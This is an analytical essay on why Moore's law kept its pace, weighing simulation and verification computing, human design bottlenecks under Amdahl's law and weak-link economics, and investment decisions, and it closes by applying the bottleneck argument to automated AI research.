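John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* charts the speed of the fastest microprocessors on standard test programs. The figures fall into five periods.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–86 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–11 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–15 | 12% | 6 years |
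| 2015–18 | 3.5% | 20 years |

They attribute the 1986 jump in growth to better processor designs on top of better transistors, and the drop after 2003 to the power limit and the difficulty of finding more instructions for a single core to execute at once. Growth in the third period was about the same as in the first. They attribute the later drops to Amdahl's law and then to the end of Moore's law.

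The last figure probably understates progress, because Intel was stuck at its 14 nm node in those years. Apple's laptop chips scored about 2,300 on the single-core part of Geekbench 6, a widely used test, in 2020 and about 4,200 in late 2025, a growth rate of roughly 12 per cent a year. Their clock speed rose from 3.2 to about 4.6 GHz over the same period, which accounts for more than half of the gain. Single processors are still improving, but at less than a quarter of the annual rate of the 1990s.

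### Thirty years in which the rule held

The end of Dennard scaling explains this slowdown well. The timing fits, the physics is well understood, and the size of the drop is close to what a fixed voltage predicts. But it cannot explain why growth failed to accelerate between 1974 and 2004. In those years smaller transistors ran faster without using more power, and when heat became a problem in the 1980s, the industry could switch to CMOS. Single-processor performance grew 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003, an increase of about 1,200 times. If giving designers faster computers could have shortened the doubling time of transistor counts much, it should have done so then.

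The end of Dennard scaling stopped the rapid growth in processor speed long before it affected transistor counts, which went on doubling about every two years on leading processors for roughly a decade. Designers stopped raising the clock speed and used many of the extra transistors for memory, which uses little power because most of it is idle at any moment. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) makes the broader claim that without the scaling rule, the heat from ever more transistors would have melted the chip. This is true only of chips that keep raising their clock speed and run everything at once.

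That decade is also a rough test of the feedback loop. Growth in single-processor performance fell by more than half after 2003, yet Intel kept releasing a new node every two years until 2014. If progress in manufacturing had depended heavily on how fast one processor could run a simulation, delays should have started sooner. The test is imperfect because the total computing available to engineers kept growing, as companies could buy more machines and run more jobs in parallel.

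## The view that simulation and checking used up the added computing power

Intel's engineers had to simulate every new chip before they made it, and each was bigger than the last. Jed, the former Intel employee, thought faster computers helped a great deal with design, though they would not speed up much of the physical experimentation in a fab. In his comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he wrote that the relationship between computing power and progress was probably "close to linear". If so, twice the computing would bring almost twice the progress, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that computers from ten years ahead would save Intel about a month per doubling.

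Jed's main example was the critical path, the slowest signal path on a chip, which limits its clock speed. Engineers find these paths and check their fixes by simulating the physics of the circuit. A more accurate simulation lets them run the chip closer to its limit. Jed said the accuracy usually depended on their computing power. Another reader had suggested that Intel could reuse an old design at a smaller size. Jed answered that shrinking a design changes its critical paths in ways nobody can entirely predict, so engineers have to simulate it again.

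If computers helped that much, design cycles should have become far shorter. According to Jed, they had stayed about the same length because chips had become hundreds of times more complex and much faster, and both changes "soak up computing power". In the earlier model, this means α is close to 1 for chip design and β is about as large. The match between two large exponents looked like an odd coincidence in that model, but it is less odd here because the extra transistors that speed up the designer's computer also go into the next chip it has to simulate.

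### Twice the gates, twice the cycles

A logic simulator calculates what every part of a circuit does at each clock tick. If the next chip has twice as many gates, each simulated tick takes about twice the work. Engineers also have to simulate more ticks, since the chip has more features to test and more ways for them to interfere with one another. If the number of ticks doubles too, the whole job takes four times the work. Computers built from the latest chips are only about twice as fast, so the job takes twice as long. The table starts with a simulation that takes one computer a week.

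| Generations later | Gates | Ticks to simulate | Work | Speed of one computer | Time on one computer | Computers needed to finish in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2 | × 2 | × 4 | × 2 | 2 weeks | 2 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 4 | × 16 | × 4 | 4 weeks | 4 |
| 5 | × 32 | × 32 | × 1,024 | × 32 | 32 weeks | 32 |
| 10 | × 1,024 | × 1,024 | × 1 million | × 1,024 | 20 years | 1,024 |

More generally, suppose the work grows as N^k, where N is the number of gates, and computers speed up in proportion to N. The time on one computer then grows as N^(k−1). If k is 1, the time stays constant. If k is 2, as in the table, a company needs twice as many computers each generation to keep the same schedule. Progress can still be steady if sales grow fast enough to pay for the computers. Similarly, a growing workforce kept the pace steady in the earlier model when α was smaller than β.

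Actual demand has grown more slowly than the table suggests. Intel's demand for design computing grew about 34 per cent a year over ten years, or by a factor of 1.8 every two years, according to slides from its IT department. That is roughly as fast as transistor counts grew, which would put k near 1, although total demand also depends on how many chips Intel was designing at once. *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy* (Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that growth of 30 to 40 per cent a year will continue or speed up. Intel then had 464,000 servers, and its design engineers ran more than 308 million jobs a week.

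Part of this growth came from buying more machines. Nallapa, Austin and colleagues (2009), in *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings*, counted 64,000 design servers, which were 80 per cent of Intel's servers. The company's total therefore rose nearly sixfold in sixteen years, or about 12 per cent a year. If demand grew by about a third a year throughout, the remaining growth of about 20 per cent a year came from each server doing more. So Intel's designers used all the added computing power of better servers and still needed more servers.

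### Logic simulation

The most detailed public figures are for the Pentium 4, which had 42 million transistors. Bentley (2001), in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor*, reports that a software model of the whole chip ran at about half a clock tick per second on the oldest computers in Intel's pool and at three to five ticks per second on Pentium III machines. At launch, the chip ran at up to 1.5 billion ticks per second. At four ticks per second, one computer would need about twelve years to simulate one second of the chip's operation.

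Intel simulated the chip on several thousand computers and kept them busy more than 90 per cent of the time. By tape-out they were simulating five to six billion clock cycles a week and had simulated about 238 billion in total. The finished chip runs that many cycles in under three minutes.

When Intel began to add Pentium 4 machines to the pool, they simulated the whole chip at about 15 ticks per second, three to five times as fast as the Pentium III machines. But the 2004 version of the Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors, three times as many as the original. Simulating this larger model would have used up most of the gain, even with no increase in the number of ticks simulated.

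Engineers kept the work from growing as fast as it does in the table, partly by testing chips in pieces. The Pentium 4 team divided the design into six clusters, such as the units that carry out instructions, and surrounded each with code that imitated its neighbours. A cluster ran much faster than the whole chip, and the team could test it months before the model of the whole chip worked. Cluster tests caught 3,411 of the 5,809 bugs the team found by running the design.

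One reader of Jed's comments was surprised that chips and computers had grown at exactly the ratio needed to keep simulation times constant. The ratio doesn't need to be exact, because a team can always run more tests. Bentley's group tracked more than 250,000 conditions involving two or more units of the chip, and about a quarter of them had never come up in simulation by the time Intel sent the design to be manufactured. A team in that position can use any amount of extra computing without finishing sooner. Its computers will always be busy, so their being busy is weak evidence that computing determined the finishing date.

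Bentley writes that new tools and methods kept validation off the project's critical path to tape-out, the chain of tasks that determines when the project ends. If he was right, the Pentium 4 took an enormous amount of simulation, but that simulation did not determine when the design was ready.

### Emulation

Engineers can avoid much of the slowness of simulation by loading the design onto an emulator, special programmable hardware where thousands of circuits work at the same time. A larger design needs a larger emulator, but emulation doesn't have to slow down in proportion to the design's size.

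Intel's slides on the original 1993 Pentium report that its emulator reached 300,000 ticks per second. Before the team had a chip, it ran trillions of ticks, started all the major operating systems and tried dozens of applications. At that speed, an emulator would run all of the Pentium 4's simulated ticks in nine days. Intel estimated that the work brought the Pentium to market a few months sooner, which suggests that faster checking shortened at least one project.

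Engineers still needed simulation alongside emulation, because a design has to be fairly complete and stable before they can load it into an emulator. Cadence, which sells emulators, says in a blog post about the processor designer Arm that simulation typically runs a design at about 100 ticks per second and emulation at millions. Arm ran tens of billions of ticks a week to finish its tests. Ten seconds of work on a one-gigahertz processor is ten billion ticks, which would take about three years to simulate at 100 ticks per second and less than three hours to emulate at a million per second.

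The largest emulators cost millions of dollars, and over thirty years manufacturers have increased their capacity much more than their speed. So emulation has also used up most of the gains from better chips.

Foster (2020), in *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, links the spread of emulation to the end of Dennard scaling. He writes that simulation had relied on rising clock speeds to get faster and could not keep up with large designs once clock speeds levelled off, especially designs that include processors and software. Projects with larger chips were more likely to use emulation. The use of prototypes built from ordinary programmable chips did not follow this trend above 80 million gates, because engineers have to split such a large design across many chips, which is a big project in itself.

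### Formal checking and timing analysis

Simulation tests only the cases that somebody thinks of or that a program generates at random. Formal checking proves that a property holds in every case, but the work can grow exponentially with the size of the circuit. A circuit with n bits of storage has 2^n possible states, so each added bit doubles the number, a problem engineers call state explosion. About 270 bits give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a modern processor stores billions of bits. If a checker had to visit every state, a computer a million times as fast could handle only 20 more bits in the same time.

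Real checkers do much better, because they describe huge sets of states with compact formulas and ignore parts of the circuit that don't affect the property. Even so, Bentley says that no tool came close to being able to check the whole Pentium 4. His colleagues concentrated on arithmetic and the logic that decodes instructions, and built up more than 10,000 proofs, which they had to rerun whenever the design changed.

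The proofs exposed just over 100 bugs. Bentley thought that about 20 of them would have escaped every other check before manufacture. One made the chip round certain products wrongly, and random inputs would trigger it about once in 5 × 10^20 multiplications. Even if every clock tick that Intel simulated had been a random multiplication, the chance of finding this bug would have been about one in two billion. Intel had recalled the original Pentium over a division error in 1994, so finding the bug was valuable, and a better method contributed much more to that than faster computers did.

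Timing analysis checks that signals arrive in time. A program adds up the delays along every path, and engineers repeat the analysis for many combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation. Because the analysis needs no test inputs, the work grows roughly with the number of gates times the number of combinations, and both have risen.

Run times that Intel (2024) published for its own design work show that extra processor cores speed up some programs much more than others. A batch of logic simulations, with one job on each core, took 59 minutes on a server with 32 cores and 33 minutes on one with 64. Timing analysis took 2 hours 40 minutes on the 32-core server and 2 hours 33 minutes on the 64-core one, because the program can use no more than 32 threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side). Intel says that design programs rarely benefit from more than 32 threads.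 Each core was only 20 per cent faster at simulation than a core in Intel's servers from about three years earlier.

### Computational lithography

The largest single calculation comes after the design is finished, when software corrects the masks. Light from one feature affects others up to roughly a micrometre away. Each smaller node packs more features into that distance, so there are more features to correct and more neighbours to account for with each one. More layers also need correcting. In 2009, Nallapa and colleagues counted 16,000 to 23,000 correction jobs for every complex layer of an Intel chip.

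By one estimate, computing the masks for one chip took about 100 processor-years in 2006. According to an NVIDIA press release (2024), a typical set took 30 million or more processor-hours, or about 3,400 processor-years. The two figures may not count processors in the same way. If they do, processor time doubled about every three and a half years, even as the processors themselves improved. At 30 million hours, the work would take 40,000 processors about a month, while a wafer spends two months or more in an advanced fab.

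Graphics processors suit this calculation because the same arithmetic applies to every part of the mask. Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys ran it 45 times as fast for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times as fast for masks with straight edges. Nvidia said that 350 systems with its H100 chips could replace 40,000 ordinary systems. A new algorithm based on generative AI then doubled the speed.

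The gain in production looks much smaller. NVIDIA (2026) reports that TSMC improves cost effectiveness or cycle time by 20 to 50 per cent over ordinary processors, for the same cost of ownership. The earlier numbers compared systems with very different prices, since an H100 server usually holds eight chips and sells for several hundred thousand dollars. Chip makers can use the gain to make curved masks, which print more accurately but need more calculation.

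Mask correction matters more to the pace of Moore's law than the other computing loads, because it affects the manufacturing process as well as the design. Nvidia points out that many process changes force engineers to redo the correction, which delays development in the fab. Jed's deliberately conservative assumption that better computers would not help process development was too cautious in this case.

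### What the verification surveys show

The design-software company Siemens EDA and the Wilson Research Group survey engineers every two years about how they check their chips. For the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, they questioned 604 people, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on programmable ones. Verification took about half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule.

The share of project time spent on verification has hardly moved. Among projects other than programmable chips, Siemens put it at 49 per cent in 2007 and 56 per cent in both 2010 and 2012. An article on the 2018 survey, Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*, gives 53 per cent and calls this remarkable given how much designs had grown. One would expect a steady share if better computers and methods only just kept up with larger chips. The share also limits the time that faster checking could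 have saved. If verification is half of a project and took no time at all, the project would still take half as long, and engineers spend much of their verification time on debugging, which they do at human speed.

The surveys also record the share of projects that get a working chip on the first attempt, without changing the design and making new masks. This share was about 30 per cent in 2014, according to Siemens, and 32 per cent in Foster's 2020 report. It then fell to 24 per cent in 2022 and 14 per cent in 2024, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. In a blog post on the latest results, Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Foster gives 5 per cent, or about 16 of the 320 respondents who worked on custom chips.

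Part of the fall may come from a change in how the survey found participants. Until 2022 it used industry lists, and from 2024 it used a company that supplies screened respondents. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) therefore advises against comparing exact figures across the change. But the falls from 32 to 24 per cent and from 14 to 5 per cent were each measured between surveys that recruited participants the same way, so the decline is probably real.

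According to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the industry appeared to absorb rising complexity over the previous twenty years, since first-attempt success stayed fairly stable. That supports Jed's view that checking and chips grew together. The recent decline in first-attempt success is harder to blame on a shortage of computing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, a Synopsys executive said that 70 per cent of repeat attempts came from design errors due to changes in the specification. If engineers have misunderstood what the chip is supposed to do, faster simulation won't correct the misunderstanding. A verification manager at Cadence described customers that had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. Some large companies also plan for as many as four repeat attempts,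 so a second attempt isn't always a failure. Siemens, Synopsys and Cadence all sell verification tools, and Foster himself warns that the survey doesn't establish a cause.

*Why Classical Architecture Loops Strain* (2026), a chapter of an online textbook from Harvard, raises the same concern about the AI tools that now propose designs. It argues that new candidates take little effort to generate but a lot to reject, so a team's progress depends on how quickly it can rule out the bad ones. In Siemens EDA's survey, 83 per cent of participants used AI somewhere in verification beyond a trial, but only 9 per cent used it broadly.

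### The objection from the clock-speed plateau

Jed said that Intel couldn't, in general, use more processors in place of faster ones. Software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and much harder to change, and few people can do it. Yudkowsky asked whether Jed therefore expected Moore's law to slow down, since the speed of single processors had levelled off. To another reader, it seemed unlikely that parallel software would improve at exactly the rate needed for Moore's law to continue undisturbed.

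Jed's answer was much more moderate than his first comment. Well-structured programs already sped up nearly in proportion to the number of processors, up to dozens and often hundreds of them. He expected Intel to keep most of its gains for about ten years. Only the rare improvements that needed a completely new way to simulate chips would suffer, and he could not predict when those would come.

In a 2012 online discussion, a participant questioned whether computing power for simulation limited the pace of Moore's law. If simulation needs a long series of steps in strict order, the participant argued, a company can only buy the fastest processor and wait, so Moore's law should have stalled when clock speeds did, but it had not. If simulation can run in parallel, Intel could have bought more computers at any time and gone faster than Moore's law. The participant doubted that Intel spent enough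 on computing for it to be the limit, and asked why, if parallel simulation was possible, Intel had not invested in it twenty years earlier.

Another participant replied that companies had not needed to do this while each new processor was faster than the last. They sped up their simulations enough to stay on schedule at the lowest cost. Buying many computers at once was poor value when machines twice as fast would be on sale in a year or two and simulation was only part of the work. The first participant answered that this made Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy and that simulation was not a bottleneck.

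Most of Intel's chip-design computing load consisted of separate jobs, which can run on separate cores without parallel programming. Nallapa and colleagues describe more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for each chip design. Intel's servers with the new four-core processors of 2009 did up to 13 times as much simulation as its servers with single-core processors, even though clock speeds had barely risen. Moore's law could therefore continue after clock speeds levelled off, even if parallel software didn't arrive at the right time. The levelling-off did hold back programs such as timing analysis, which can use only a limited number of cores.

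But the participant was wrong about the money. Intel had 64,000 design servers by 2009, and its IT department claims to have saved $11.4 billion on data centres between 2010 and 2024, an average of about $760 million a year. Intel has also estimated that it pays about $4 in design-software licences for every $1 it spends on servers, so doubling its computers would cost far more than the hardware.

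This gives a reason to buy only as much computing as the schedule required, but it does not explain the schedule. The defender of Jed's view imagined an engineer who spends 30 per cent of the time waiting for simulations. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast computers would make that engineer only about 1.4 times as productive. The Pentium's emulator and Bentley's account of the Pentium 4 suggest an effect of about that size or smaller. With unlimited free computing, Intel would probably have finished its designs some months sooner and then waited for the next process node.

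## The view that human designers remained the bottleneck

An engineer who waits for simulations 30 per cent of the time spends the other 70 per cent deciding what to build, writing code and working out why tests failed. If this kind of work took up most of a project, better computers could shorten the project only a little, and the feedback from computers to chip design would have stayed weak however powerful the computers became. Amdahl's law applies here as it did to the wafer runs, but the limit is people's thinking time.

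### From processors to design teams

In the 1960s some computer designers wanted to build faster machines by connecting many processors. Gene Amdahl of IBM thought they expected too much. Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary jobs went on "housekeeping", or organising data, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to have to be done one step at a time. A machine dedicated to a single purpose might halve it but was very unlikely to cut it to a third, so he concluded that extra processors could never make a computer more than five to seven times as fast.

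His paper contains no equations. The usual formula is

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets.

Suppose a chip design takes 24 months, of which 9.6 months (40 per cent) is computing and 14.4 months is human work.

| Speed of computers | Months of computing | Months of human work | Total | Speedup | Gain in design speed from 1% faster computers |
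|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 24.0 | 1 | 0.40% |
| × 2 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 19.2 | 1.25 | 0.25% |
| × 4 | 2.4 | 14.4 | 16.8 | 1.43 | 0.14% |
| × 8 | 1.2 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 1.54 | 0.08% |
| × 32 | 0.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 1.63 | 0.02% |
| Infinite | 0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 1.67 | 0 |

The first doubling of computer speed saves nearly five months, and the third saves little more than one. Even with infinitely fast computers, the project would still take more than 14 months.

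The last column shows the feedback exponent α, which the earlier model treated as constant. Here it falls from 0.40 to 0.02 after five doublings, or about ten years of Moore's law. Feedback like this can start out strong and become very weak even if chips never get harder to design.

### Halving the human work

Once computing takes almost no time, a team can speed up only by handing more of its own work to computers. It must automate 50 per cent of the project to finish twice as fast as at the start, 75 per cent to finish four times as fast, and 87.5 per cent to finish eight times as fast. Each further doubling requires automating half of the remaining human work.

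On this view, automatic layout, logic synthesis, and placement and routing each brought a one-time gain in designers' productivity. If drawing the layout takes a quarter of a team's time, a program that does all of it makes the team 1.33 times as fast. A better layout program may produce a denser chip, but it cannot save the team any more time on drawing.

The history of Intel's design tools partly fits this view. Gelsinger and colleagues write that automation moved up from layout to circuits and then to logic. The design flow of the 486 remained basically the same through later generations, though better programs replaced the original ones. Intel kept its own hardware description language for about 20 years, until 2005. Designers still started from register-transfer code, and no higher-level synthesis had emerged for processors. The tools therefore took over a great deal of work in the 1980s,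 but after that the division of work between people and software stayed roughly the same.

People also limited how fast new tools came into use. Many designers resisted methods that took away their control over details. Getting Intel's project groups to agree on a common library of standard cells was one of the most difficult and political assignments in the company, because each group wanted some cells of its own.

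The same account also contains evidence against this view. Gelsinger and his co-authors say that from the 1990s, giving design teams more computing power produced a very significant gain in productivity. On the Pentium, a program that compared hand-drawn circuits with the register-transfer code also eliminated the work of writing tests for that comparison. Software sometimes removed a human task, and faster machines then made the software more useful.

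### Why the human share did not vanish

If computers got 32 times as fast and the project stayed the same, computing would fall to 2 per cent of the total time, as in the table. But Intel's computers remained busy because the projects grew. John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories had made a similar observation about scientific computing in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), which described three physics programs running on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of each program had to run in sequence, so Amdahl's law allowed a speedup of about 110 to 200. Gustafson's team measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

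The measurements differed because the team had enlarged the problems. Scientists who get a bigger machine rarely run the old problem on it. They use a finer grid or more time steps until the job takes as long as they are willing to wait. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and let the parallel part of the work grow:

scaled speedup = (1 − p) + p × s

Here p is the share of time that the new, faster machine spends on the parallel part.

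A chip team can do the same with its 24 months. If its computers become eight times as fast, it can still spend 9.6 months computing and do simulation and layout that used to take 76.8 months. Including the 14.4 months of human work, the team does 3.8 times as much as before. The chip still takes 24 months, but it is larger or better tested.

Gustafson's calculation assumes that the sequential part does not grow with the problem. Whether this holds for a chip depends on what the designers add. The 486 was the first chip in its family to include a cache, a small fast memory of 8 kilobytes. At the usual six transistors per bit, the cache used about 390,000 transistors, a third of the total, and its designers could repeat one small cell 65,536 times. The 486 also gained a large unit for floating-point arithmetic, which needed new design work throughout. We would expect a team short of designers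 to use many of its extra transistors for memory, and chip makers did. The shortage of design effort probably affected what the transistors did more than how many there were.

Specification, architecture and debugging proved the hardest work to automate. Software can compare two architectures once somebody has described them, but the choice depends on what customers will want several years later. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) observes the same pattern in research, where computers invert matrices extremely quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. Such tasks also remain because engineers automate what they can. Amdahl wrote of the bottlenecks in computers that "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks".

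### Team sizes and engineers' time

About a hundred people eventually worked on the 486, which is 12,000 transistors per person, five times as many as the whole 4004 had. If the 4004 took five people, the team grew twentyfold in 18 years and the number of transistors about 520-fold. Transistors per designer therefore rose about 26-fold, doubling roughly every four years. On a logarithmic scale, hiring accounted for about half of the growth in transistors, and the rise in transistors per designer for the other half. That rise came partly from better tools and partly from the cache, which needed few designers.

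Ordinary custom chips have much smaller teams. In the 2022 industry survey, the mean peak number of design and verification engineers had grown to about 12, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Beyond The Water Cooler*, on the 2020 survey, also reports rising headcounts and describes controlling them as perhaps one of the industry's biggest challenges. Companies kept adding people after decades of automation, probably because computers still could not do some of the work.

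Verification takes about half of project time, and designers spent 49 per cent of their time on it in 2022. Siemens' *The 2018 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* found that verification engineers spent 39 per cent of their time on debugging in 2016 and 44 per cent in 2018. Debugging was still their largest single activity in 2022. Siemens adds that it is hard to schedule because it varies greatly from one project to the next.

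If verification is half of a project and debugging is 44 per cent of verification, debugging takes about a fifth of the whole. Even if everything else were instant, the project would be only about 4.5 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a task's share grows if it does not get faster and the others do, which fits the rise in debugging's share of verification from 39 to 44 per cent. But two surveys are thin evidence for a trend, and some debugging time is spent waiting for tests to run again. The figures also come from a period when Moore's law was already slowing, so they are weaker evidence about the 1980s and 1990s, when it kept its pace.

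AI may now be making debugging less of a bottleneck. In Siemens EDA's 2026 survey, debugging was one of the leading uses of AI in verification, and faster debugging was one of the benefits participants reported most often.

### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of the argument. In 1967 William Baumol described a "cost disease", in which industries with slow productivity growth make up a growing share of the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) and conclude that growth is held back by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

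Their model treats output Y as the combination of many tasks:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). Even if the first task becomes infinitely productive, Y rises only to Y₂. Every task is essential in this way whenever σ is below 1, and economists call the tasks that limit output weak links.

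Aghion and his co-authors then treat research as a set of such tasks. Suppose a new tool automates some of these tasks and no others are automated later. Machines become cheap and plentiful, so the supply of new ideas comes to depend on the researchers and the tasks they still do. Provided that ideas keep getting harder to find, growth then returns to its old rate, as it does after a one-off invention in the earlier model.

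The result changes if a constant fraction of the tasks people still do is automated every year. People then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which raises what they get done by a constant percentage each year, and growth settles at a steady exponential rate. In one of the paper's simulations, growth settles at about 2 per cent a year while the automated share of tasks approaches 100 per cent. For growth to accelerate, the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year would have to keep rising.

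This could explain why automation in chip design led to steady growth, although the model simply assumes that the fraction is constant. Automation alone could not have sped up design as fast as Moore's law required for long. To halve the time needed to design a given chip every two years, a team would have to automate half its remaining work every two years. After twenty years, the human part of a 24-month project would take less than a day.

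### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much automation had contributed to growth in several American industries. They needed the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistics office collects. They had ChatGPT's research tool list the tasks that were essential to each industry throughout the period and that people could in principle do, then judge how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic".

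They combined these shares with official data on output, labour and capital. They set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, and assumed that businesses automate the tasks with high labour costs first. Intel's habit of building tools for whatever took the most labour fits that assumption. The table gives their results for the private business sector and for the industry that makes computers and electronics, with productivity defined as output per combined unit of labour and capital.

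| | Private business, 1950–2023 | Computers and electronics, 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth per year | 1.2% | 12.8% |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Machines' yearly improvement compared with people's | At least 3.6 points faster | At least 9.5 points faster |
| Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in the first year | At least 87% | At least 20% |

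For the last row, they let machines and people improve at their historical rates but kept machines from taking over any new tasks. Improving the machines soon stopped helping, because the tasks still done by people limited the overall gain. They found that almost all the gain from automation came in the years after a machine took over a task, when it improved faster than a person would have, because the machine and the person cost the same at the moment of the switch.

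If automation had been frozen in 1987, the computer industry would have lost a fifth of its productivity growth, the smallest loss, while cars, shops and software would each have lost at least half. The computer industry probably would have lost less because smaller transistors made its product better whether people or machines did the work. Losing a fifth would still have lengthened the time for its productivity to double from 5.4 years to about 6.7.

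The industry's automation rate also gives a rough estimate of the feedback loop's strength. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, automating 4.2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year made the industry's workers about 6 per cent a year more productive. Computing power that doubles every two years grows by about 35 per cent a year on the same logarithmic scale. If better computers caused all of this automation and human tasks were the main limit, the feedback exponent was about 6/35, or 0.17. That is far above the 0.012 implied by Yudkowsky's guess and far below the near-proportional effect that Jed described at Intel. This estimate covers the whole industry, including factories, so the figure for chip design alone could differ.

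These numbers depend heavily on what ChatGPT reported. If the true automation rate was half as high, the gap between machines and people in the computer industry would shrink from 9.5 points to 2. The choice of σ matters less in that industry, where values from 0.1 to 0.5 put the lost growth at 14 to 30 per cent. For private business, the same range gives 57 to 134 per cent, and the top figure means that productivity would have fallen without automation.

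Other evidence also suggests σ is below 1. The share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, although computing power grew enormously. If cheap computing could easily have replaced other things, businesses would have spent a growing share on it.

### Research by people and AI systems

Several 2026 papers apply the argument to AI research, where the researchers' tools are AI systems. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a project as a series of decisions, some of them too new for an AI agent to make without a person. People also have to check the agent's work. In Liang's simulations, a highly capable agent that could correct its own errors cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but a project twice as large still took twice the human effort. Human effort stops growing with project size only if people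 are no longer needed for any decisions or checks.

Liang admits that this result follows almost directly from his assumptions. He assumes that design decisions are roughly independent, so each new one takes some effort, but this does not hold in chip design. A line of register-transfer code settles thousands of later decisions about gates and wires, and a repeated memory cell settles far more. This is why human effort per transistor fell steeply.

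*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes efficiency, which is how much research an AI system does with a given amount of computing, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. For AI progress to speed up with a fixed number of people and computers, each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both the supply of automated research labour and the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research produces 1.07 doublings of the supply and 3.45 doublings of the limit, though both figures are very uncertain, and finds acceleration in 49 per cent of his simulations.

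If Amdahl's law explains the history of chips, the tasks that software could not do held back chip design. Faster computers sped up the automated tasks every two years, but the share of tasks that software could do grew much more slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues list human labour among several possible bottlenecks in AI research. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability made research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been around 9 per cent since the first coding agents appeared, and that it is rising.

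### If the last tasks go too

Amdahl's limit, 1/(1 − p), grows without bound as p approaches 1. If computers did 99 per cent of the 24-month project, the human part would take about a week. If they did all of it, the weak links would no longer slow growth, every doubling of computer speed would halve the project's length, and the feedback exponent would jump to 1.

People who expect rapid growth from AI think the tasks humans still do will be automated quickly. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of their disagreement with economists to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones will consider. Jones and Tonetti project growth approaching 10 per cent by then if the whole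 economy automates as fast as the computer industry did.

The two sides agree on much of the mechanism. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes if machines eventually do everything, and it falls back to the rate at which people improve if even 3 per cent of tasks always need a person. If automation proceeds at the pace of private business, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years. A long record of steady growth is therefore weak evidence about whether the last tasks will be automated.

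Acceleration may not require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but progress still speeds up if their share of the tasks shrinks fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reaches a similar conclusion from a model that covers both software and hardware, but notes that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow research.

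While transistor counts were doubling every two years, people still decided what to build, wrote the register-transfer code and looked for the bugs.

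## The view that investment and markets set the pace

On the economic view, the pace of Moore's law was largely a business decision. Intel's managers, for example, decided to release a new processor every two years before their engineers had the tools to deliver one. Companies either saw no profit in going faster or could not afford to. Better computers would then have made each generation cheaper to design without making it arrive sooner.

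### Moore's own economics

Moore's 1965 forecast was about when a large chip would become worth making. As Mollick points out, Moore thought engineers could already build a chip with 65,000 components using the precision they had. The open question was "under what circumstances we should do it", since defects still made chips that large too expensive.

Chipmakers also needed buyers. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), Moore recalled a panel of executives in 1964. One predicted that the industry would produce 750 million logic gates a year within about ten years, another that a single wafer would hold 250,000 gates, and a third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together, the three forecasts implied that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year and would spend $30,000 making them. The wafer forecasts were about right, but the demand forecast was far too low because each fall in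 price brought uses the panel had not counted.

Moore also noticed that the price of finished silicon had stayed at around a billion dollars an acre, or about 25 cents per square millimetre, for as long as he had been in the business. A company that doubled its density could therefore sell twice as many transistors for the same money. One that fell behind had higher costs and slower chips, a combination Moore called "competitively catastrophic".

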